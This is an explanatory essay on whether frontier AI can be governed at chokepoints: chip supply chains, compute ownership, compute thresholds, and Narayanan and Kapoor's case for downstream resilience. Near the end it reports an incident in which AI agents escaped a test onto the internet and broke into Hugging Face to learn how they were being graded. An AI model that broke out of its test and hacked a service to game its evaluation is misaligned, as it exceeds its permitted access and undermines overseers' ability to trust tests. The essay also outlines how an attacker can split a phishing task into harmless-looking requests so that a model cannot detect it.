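# Is frontier AI progress concentrated enough to be governed at chokepoints?

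## What a chokepoint is and what frontier AI is made from

In AI governance, a chokepoint is an input or actor that developers cannot do without, and that few enough parties control for a government to intervene. A government that wanted to slow, inspect or license the most advanced AI could regulate chip sales, inspect the data centres that house the chips, impose legal duties on the few companies that train the largest models, or try to restrict what researchers publish. Developers could get around some of these measures much more easily than others, mostly because of what goes into the models.

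Frontier models are general-purpose models that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, with capabilities at or near the highest that any developer has reached at the time. Because that level keeps rising, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now.

### The ingredients

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to AI. Skilled people have to combine them, and all of this costs money.

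Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips that companies connect by the tens of thousands inside data centres. Data means text, images and code, much of it from the internet, along with examples that paid workers write or grade and a growing amount of material that other AI models generate. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and people can find them without a larger budget. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's leading models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

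Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. A company's total spending is far larger because it also includes research and serving customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure between July and September 2026.

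Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, which set the strength of the connections between the many simple processing units in its neural network. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

The inputs therefore fall into two kinds, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Chips and data centres are physical. While one developer is using a chip, another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Data, methods and weights are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Secrecy protects information for a time, but once it is published, it is almost impossible to withdraw. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the United States government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

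Some companies keep their models' weights on their own or rented servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and a developer cannot recall a model once it is released. Even when a model's weights stay secret, developers can partly copy it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, but distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

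Skilled staff don't fit neatly into either kind. Like a chip, a researcher can work in only one place at a time, but a researcher can also change employers and take knowledge of the methods along.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training sets a model's weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model processes enormous amounts of data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. This stage has usually taken less compute and more human labour. Inference means running the trained model, which happens each time somebody asks a chatbot a question. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the leading companies serve enormous numbers of answers.

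The distinction between training compute and inference compute matters less than it did. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, so developers can improve performance by using more compute when the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this extra compute and to post-training, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs.

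Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it uses. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* includes the same report's estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025.

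Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, is the common yardstick for speed. It can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. At that rated speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to complete 10^26 operations, and 10,000 of them would take about two months. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its rated 8-bit speed by the H100's (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about two and a half. The unit ignores differences in memory and networking, which affect how much useful work a chip does, but it lets analysts add different kinds of chips together.

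Global AI computing capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of them (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million), and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI were each using between 0.6 and 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The central estimates for the five add up to roughly 6 million, so well over half of the world's AI compute was not being used to develop or serve frontier models. These totals date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

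Two further findings from Epoch AI affect what a government could learn from monitoring compute. First, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The FLOP count of a finished model therefore leaves out most of the compute used to develop it. Second, AI developers don't necessarily own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

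### Three meanings of "concentrated"

People who call AI concentrated often mean different things. The forum essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three of them. Development is concentrated when a few organisations produce most of the leading models. Services are concentrated when a few companies host the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated when a few people decide what the systems do.

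Development, services and control can be concentrated to different degrees. One company might develop the best open-weight model while hundreds of others host it. Or one company might both develop and host a model while a billion customers decide what to use it for. According to the essay, development is clearly concentrating and services probably are, while control remains spread among users.

A commenter on the essay objected that the three form a chain, because a company that dominates development and hosting can cut users off. The author replied that Amazon owns its cloud servers and could in principle switch a customer off, but it lives on rental income and contracts bind it, so customers have wide practical freedom over what they run. That describes ordinary commerce fairly, but the commenter's point matters more for a government looking for a chokepoint, because the government would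 want to direct the company's power to cut off access, however seldom the company uses it. A chokepoint can therefore exist further up the chain even when control is spread among many users.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

In *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, Wood (2026) of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, uses "chokepoint" only for concentrated points that a wider system must pass through, where disruption has effects far beyond the point itself. Skilled labour is his example of something that can be scarce without being a chokepoint. A shortage of engineers raises costs and slows an industry, but there is usually no single place where somebody could shut off the supply.

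An input or actor is a chokepoint for governing AI only if few parties hold it, developers have no good substitute, a government can see what is happening early enough to act, and control lasts long enough to matter.

**Few holders.** Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of AI production. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, scored 8,100, while use of frontier models scored about 1,150. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many developers' models, so it excludes people who use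 ChatGPT or Claude directly, and the true value could well be higher.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted business relationships in more than 13,000 public documents. They too found compute and hardware more concentrated than models. However, their searches started from 36 model developers, and a count of business relationships is only a rough measure of market power.

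The answer also depends on whether one counts organisations or countries. Akimitsu's concentration index for the organisations that produce frontier models was only about 490 in 2025. When he grouped the organisations by country, the index was far higher, rising from about 3,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2026 as production became concentrated in the United States and China. The 2026 figure is provisional and runs only to July.

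Edward Fishman, a scholar of economic warfare at the Council on Foreign Relations, defines chokepoints in Goldman Sachs' *Edward Fishman on Economic Chokepoints* (2026) as areas where one country holds a dominant position and few if any substitutes exist. An input's price is a poor guide to whether it is a chokepoint. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. Its price could double and chip buyers would hardly notice, but manufacturers that need gallium can't make chips without it. Cutting off the supply could therefore stop production, even though a tax would have little effect. AI chips, by contrast, take up a large part of a frontier developer's budget, so both higher prices and a cutoff would hurt.

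**Visible early enough.** Large data centres need land, building permits and a great deal of electricity, and most of them show up in satellite images. But Sastry and colleagues caution that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not show an inspector which model is running there. Another option is to track the chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips. It favours tracking them for agreements between rival states, since a state might build secret data centres or spread one training run over many sites. Methods are usually not visible early enough, because outsiders typically learn of a new training technique when somebody publishes it, which is too late to withhold it.

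Control over a chokepoint may not last, because countries that feel exposed try to build alternatives. Fishman told Goldman Sachs that China has put hundreds of billions of dollars into its chip industry in response to American export controls. He thinks China's hold over rare-earth minerals could also weaken within five years as other suppliers start up. He considers chip controls much harder to enforce than financial sanctions, because chips pass through many suppliers and resellers while large international payments pass through a few banks. How long control needs to last depends on the aim. A government may need a few months to test a model before release, but to keep a rival state from reaching a capability at all, it needs control for as long as the capability matters.

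An actor can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a company with the world's best model can be located and is the only holder of that model's weights, but another company may build an equally good model next year.

### Thresholds, licences and the three views

Two legal instruments, compute thresholds and licences, recur throughout the debate. A compute threshold applies duties to a model or its developer once training compute passes a set number of FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, required American companies to notify the government about models that used more than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A licence requirement goes further by forbidding an activity, such as training, releasing or exporting a model, until the government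 gives permission. Both instruments need something the government can find and measure, so proposals for either tend to start from compute.

Informed people hold three main views on whether such measures could work. The first is that frontier AI depends on so few chipmakers, data centres and developers that governments can steer it by acting on them. The second is that capability comes from knowledge that many people already share or would soon find, so restricting any one holder changes little. The third is that the leaders' advantage is real but temporary, and control at chokepoints gains a limited amount of time.

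## The case for chokepoints: few chipmakers, few data centres, few developers

People who think governments can govern frontier AI through chokepoints usually begin with compute. Sastry and colleagues, who make the fullest version of the argument, claim that the most capable models need more compute than all but a few organisations can obtain, and that governments can control compute more easily than any other input to a model.

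Between 2010 and 2023, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing roughly 350 million-fold. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which compounds to roughly 40- to 90-fold over 13 years. Developers made up the difference mainly by spending far more money to buy many more chips.

Developers kept spending on compute because the returns were fairly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute tends to cut a model's error on its training task by roughly the same percentage, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that scaling laws are a poor guide to particular skills, which can appear with little warning. But a developer could still be reasonably confident that buying more chips would produce a better model. Compute also limited who could copy a result. The first groups to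 reproduce GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

### Why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs

According to Sastry and colleagues, compute suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated supply chain produces it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, so inspectors have few places to look. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speeds to estimate roughly how large a training run a site could support. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields.

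The paper scores each ingredient of AI on these four properties. Compute gets "high" on all of them. Algorithms get "low" for detectability and excludability, data gets "low" for detectability and concentration, and both get "medium" for the rest. A finished model scores "high" only for concentration, because few organisations can produce one. These scores are the authors' judgement, and the single "low" for the excludability of algorithms covers everything from techniques in published papers to techniques a company has kept secret.

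Most product law covers sale and use, but Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only finished AI models would be too late for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and criminals or hostile states could steal the weights and ignore the rules. A dangerous model might also do harm inside the company that built it, before release. They therefore want some regulation of development as well, where compute is the input a regulator is most likely to notice.

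The paper describes several ways a government could use this control. It could require cloud companies to check who their largest customers are and report very large jobs. Governments could jointly keep a registry of AI chips. They could also steer computing time towards defensive or beneficial work, or require several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts. The co-authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable.

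One of them, Belfield, later went further. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposed making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. A company that refused could not build a large cluster, and a state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import the chips. He thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because nobody else could pay for a frontier training run.

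### The supply chain, step by step

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. Somewhat more companies supply other tools. By Akimitsu's figures, five firms have 70% of the overall chipmaking equipment market, and three have 74% of the chip-design software market.

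The next step is fabrication, which Taiwan's TSMC dominates. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. Its share of foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates by the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Citing the same research, 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap ones for televisions and power supplies, so they probably understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. Akimitsu reports that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, but that figure comes from a 2021 study.

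An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make essentially all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures reported in the Korean news article *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The market now looks more competitive, but a government that wanted to monitor HBM would still have the same three companies to watch.

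TSMC appears again at the packaging stage, where it does about 90% of the advanced work that joins memory to processor.

Nvidia leads in chip design. Akimitsu cites an analysts' estimate that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI computing. Nvidia's share of computing power must be smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock of its own chips, called TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). That is about a fifth of all the AI compute that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. A rule that applied to TSMC, which manufactures chips for both companies, would cover Google's TPUs, but one that applied only to Nvidia would not.

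Cloud companies then install the chips and rent them out. The three largest take 63% of cloud infrastructure revenue, though that figure covers all cloud computing, not just AI.

The list of firms is short, but they answer to several governments. The United States is home to Nvidia, Micron and the big cloud companies, but it relies on the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea for most HBM. It needs those governments to cooperate, or some way to pressure them. China has its own chokepoint in gallium, because it produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. Akimitsu notes that China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

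*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, would have inspectors monitor EUV machines, HBM production, processor fabrication and each later step up to server assembly. The commentary argues that such a narrow chain would be fairly easy for outsiders to monitor and hard for a state to copy in secret, but concedes that China already has an emerging chain that makes some notable AI chips. It also raises the case of a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws, after which it could keep making chips for years.

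Supporters of chokepoint governance end up defending a kind of concentration that competition authorities normally try to reduce. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the narrow supply chain a governance asset and recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to accept future inspections. Akimitsu treats the same concentration as a strategic vulnerability and wants industrial policy to reduce it. These aims are partly compatible. New plants in the United States or Europe would make the world less dependent on Taiwan and still be in places that might welcome inspectors. The aims conflict when every large state wants its own complete chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that controls built on concentrated manufacturing can last only as long as the concentration does.

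### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The most detailed public estimates of who holds AI chips come from Epoch AI. Its researchers start with the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report, work out how many chips that represents, and divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Since many of these inputs are uncertain, they run the calculation many times with different plausible values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. They publish the median result and a range that covers the middle 90% of results.

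Five American hyperscalers, companies with very large fleets of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI puts their share at 63% in early 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

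The hyperscalers rent out much of the computing power they own, so Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts that into computing power by assuming a likely mix of chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch has to estimate how much of the parent company's computing power goes to frontier AI, so the ranges are wide.

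| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation at the time, so the five developers were using about 38% of the total.

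That percentage is quite uncertain. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and the figure of 16 million assumes that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the five developers' share rises to 51%. The estimate of 6.1 million for their combined use is also uncertain. It would be 4.3 million if all five estimates were at the bottom of their ranges and 8.8 million if all were at the top, though errors that large in the same direction are unlikely.

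On the central estimates, about 10 million H100-equivalents were used for other things. According to Epoch AI, likely uses include smaller developers' language models, open-weight models that companies run for customers, systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, and models for video, biology and robotics.

Rules for the hyperscalers would cover most AI compute, whoever was using it, while rules for the five leading developers would probably miss more than half. The hyperscaler rules would still miss the 29% that other owners held, which came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the five leading developers were using.

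Someone who favours chokepoints could reply that scattered chips do not make up a frontier cluster, and that the leading developers' compute is concentrated at a few very large sites. The evidence for this is good. SpaceXAI's two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held around 550,000 of its 615,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had about 500,000, some 40% of its total, on a single Amazon campus in Indiana.

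A regulator with a list of chip owners would still not know who is training what. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire Memphis data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The chips stayed in the same building under the same owner, but their use passed from one frontier developer to another. A regulator would learn of such a change only if companies that rent out compute had to report their customers.

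The leading developers' share of the world's computing power will probably grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Rules for a few developers would then cover much more of the world's computing power than they would now.

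### The cost of entry

OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers leading the build-out now put most of their operating profits into capital spending, which they have been raising by about 70% a year.

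A newcomer with unlimited funds would still need electricity, which money can't always buy quickly. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008.

Belfield expected these costs to keep rising. If the trends he saw in 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than any university, start-up or open-source group could raise.

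But the trillion-dollar total overstates the barrier for a new developer. It pays for advertising systems and general cloud services as well as frontier models, and it buys enough capacity to serve a billion or more users. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. About half of its compute went to research and development, which suggests that its R&D compute cost around $8 billion. That is a small fraction of a trillion dollars, but still more than most companies could raise. A newcomer can reduce the upfront cost by renting chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it would usually have to rent them from the same few cloud companies that a government would regulate.

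Belfield says his case depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models. It would be much weaker, he says, if developers found far more efficient algorithms, could not get enough electricity to one site, or learned to spread a training run across many smaller sites.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Supporters often compare AI chips with uranium. Uranium ore is mined and processed into a concentrate. Enrichment plants then raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a little for power stations and a lot for weapons. Sastry and colleagues see a similar sequence in AI, where factories make chips and developers use them to train models that can be safe or dangerous. Both processes are long, expensive and hard to hide.

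The nuclear precedent is encouraging because controls on nuclear material have worked fairly well. Inspectors keep records of who holds the material and where it goes, and check those records with serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, partly through illegal supply networks, but few other states have done so since the controls began. Sastry and colleagues think inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre in much the same way.

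Belfield goes further, describing the AI supply chain as more concentrated than the one for fissile material. He points out that each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chain have one to three. His numbers support a narrower conclusion, because they cover makers of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, not producers of uranium or plutonium, and because he compares the whole nuclear list with the most concentrated steps in AI.

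Chips also differ from uranium in ways that would make an inspector's job harder. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick it up and inspectors can check a sample against its paperwork, whereas chips emit nothing distinctive. Inspectors can also infer a good deal about what an owner plans to do with uranium from how enriched it is, but the same H100 can be used to rank advertisements, predict how proteins fold or train a dangerous model.

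Companies sell millions of AI chips, mostly for uses that no government wants to stop. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 43,000 H100s for three months, if they averaged 30% of their rated 16-bit speed. That is about 0.2% of the computing power that vendors had sold by the end of 2025, so inspectors could account for 99% of the total and still miss enough for several such runs at once. Power use would give them another clue, since 43,000 H100s need around 55 megawatts. They could also ignore most of the world's chips, as data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. Still, they would need either very accurate records or a reliable way to find large clusters after the chips had gone missing.

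The most serious difference is that leaked model weights are easier to use than leaked nuclear weapon designs. States that obtained such designs have often been unable to build a bomb because they lacked the material and the practical skill. Model weights are the finished product of training, and Sastry and colleagues point out that once a developer or a thief publishes them, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without the chips that trained it.

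## The case against: AI capability as the product of widely shared knowledge

Critics of chokepoint governance see leaked weights as one example of a general problem. They argue that capability comes mostly from knowledge, which spreads even if governments restrict chips, and that governments cannot take back what researchers already know about training models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society roughly as electricity and the internet did, over decades, as people build products and reorganise their work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their core thesis that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If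 they are right, governments have many chances to act between the end of training and any damage, and less reason to try to control who trains models.

### Why nonproliferation might fail

Narayanan and Kapoor use the nuclear term "nonproliferation" for any attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are chip export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models. Their argument does not apply to every chokepoint proposal. A chip registry or a duty to report large training runs does not by itself limit access to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers.

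Many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, so the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread. The cost of training keeps small companies out, but Narayanan and Kapoor call it insignificant for rich organisations and states. Shutting them out would take more international coordination than governments have ever managed, and criminals would ignore licensing rules. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also keep lowering the cost of a given capability, so a regulator who began by watching the largest data centres would have to watch smaller and smaller ones.

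OpenAI alone spends too much on compute for the cost of frontier AI to be called "insignificant," but a state that only wants to match last year's models needs to spend much less.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, extends the argument. It contends that nuclear controls were enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This is hard to accept for frontier training, which needs chips that very few companies can make. It is much more plausible for capabilities the frontier had several months ago, because people can get these by downloading an open-weight model.

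To close off that route, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to the strongest hosted ones. It might then need to approve each release, or control where researchers can work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. The US government once treated encryption software as an arms export, sought built-in access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action later undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The precedent applies well to methods and weights, but less well to chips, because encryption software ran on ordinary computers.

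### Licensing and single points of failure

Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would do harm where it succeeded. Fewer companies would compete to supply models, and more applications would depend on each one, so an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in all of them. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most computers ran the same software. A society that relied on restricting models to a few companies would be badly exposed if a thief leaked the weights, a safety technique failed, or an adversary learned to train its own model. Only the licensed companies' staff would have the deep access that some safety research needs. But the cost of compute already keeps most companies out of frontier development, and it isn't clear how much worse licensing would make this.

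Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing on political grounds, because it restricts people who have harmed nobody, based on a forecast that informed people dispute. They regard the published probabilities of AI catastrophe as personal judgements, because nobody has a record comparable to the past accidents that car insurers use to estimate risk. They think a liberal state should not limit freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject.

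### Defences where the harm occurs

They propose resilience instead, a concept they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice, this means placing most defences downstream of the model, where an attacker tries to use what it produced.

An attacker might use AI to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. The attacker asks a model to collect public information about the staff, pick likely targets and write each of them a friendly email. Each request looks like ordinary marketing work. Only the attacker's software links the steps, so the model lacks the information to detect the attack, and a developer who trained it to refuse such requests would also block honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. For biological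 weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs supplies, equipment and laboratory skill.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers as an earlier case in which society absorbed a powerful attack tool without restricting it. These programs find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. They have outperformed people at this for years and are free to download, but they became mainly a defensive tool because defenders adopted them and had better access to the systems being tested. The wider history of internet security was rougher, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

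Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would be useful under almost any forecast. The exception is encouraging competition and open model releases. This would help if AI resembles earlier technologies, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and that nonproliferation might help contain one. They don't think a compromise can remove this conflict. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

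Much therefore depends on whether AI that could escape human control is coming soon. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. If the group is right about the speed, defences that take years to build would arrive too late.

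Resilience also requires many people to do their jobs well. Legislators must fund the work, agencies must cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies must fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for this sort of work and has done little of it so far. A large part of the appeal of restricting a few companies is that the process can start with one decision by the executive.

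Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) reached the internet during a test. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find out how the test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They still see the episode mainly as a security failure, and still prefer defences against specific risks to general limits on AI.

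The concession matters because their original argument placed the risk at deployment, and harm during testing comes earlier. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise themselves. These rules would not limit who may build AI, but at the frontier they would apply to the same few developers that chokepoint proposals target.

### Does more compute mean more risk?

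A government that regulates models by training compute assumes that compute is some indication of danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, distillation from stronger models, training on instructions and human preferences, and techniques that use more compute when the model runs. Most of these add little to the total compute used in training. A new architecture can completely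 change the relationship between compute and performance. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to training compute, which also depends on how much data the model processes, so a small model can still require a fairly large training run. The comparisons show new small models beating old large ones, but a developer using today's methods might still gain from more chips. Hooker herself expects the largest systems to keep growing, at least in the short term. She proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts to each year's models, and combining compute with other measures of risk.

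Later evidence supports both sides. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an early defence of thresholds in the AI publication Transformer, replied that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which reasoned better than its predecessor despite less pre-training. But a later Transformer analysis attributes the reduced pre-training to market pressure for a quick release and a shortage of computing power, which it reports was easing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) still found compute strongly correlated with capability.

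Small models have kept improving. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 models and found that the size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen as much as tenfold in a year. Its simulations suggest that many harmful social campaigns could run on consumer hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that a developer might make up for a training run one-hundredth the size by letting the model reason for longer or try many times. That would make a threshold on training compute less effective, but the developer would still need chips because each difficult question would take more computation.

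*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute can be a practical bottleneck for frontier research and still be a poor proxy for the risk that somebody will turn a model into a weapon. If the danger is a particular capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the cost of training a model with that capability falls every year after the first model reaches it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the cost of training to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years. On that trend, someone in 2029 could match the best models of 2024 for about the price of a family car. If the danger lies in having the most capable system in the world, cheap models that match older ones matter less, and the leader will probably still need a great deal of compute.

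### Simple methods and open science

Critics of chokepoints often add that AI methods are simple once somebody has found them. In an afternoon, a competent engineer can understand the idea of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Many of the likely next steps are also public knowledge, and thousands of researchers could list them. For instance, to help an AI system work on one task for weeks, a developer might train it on longer tasks, or have it summarise its earlier work or store notes it can look up later.

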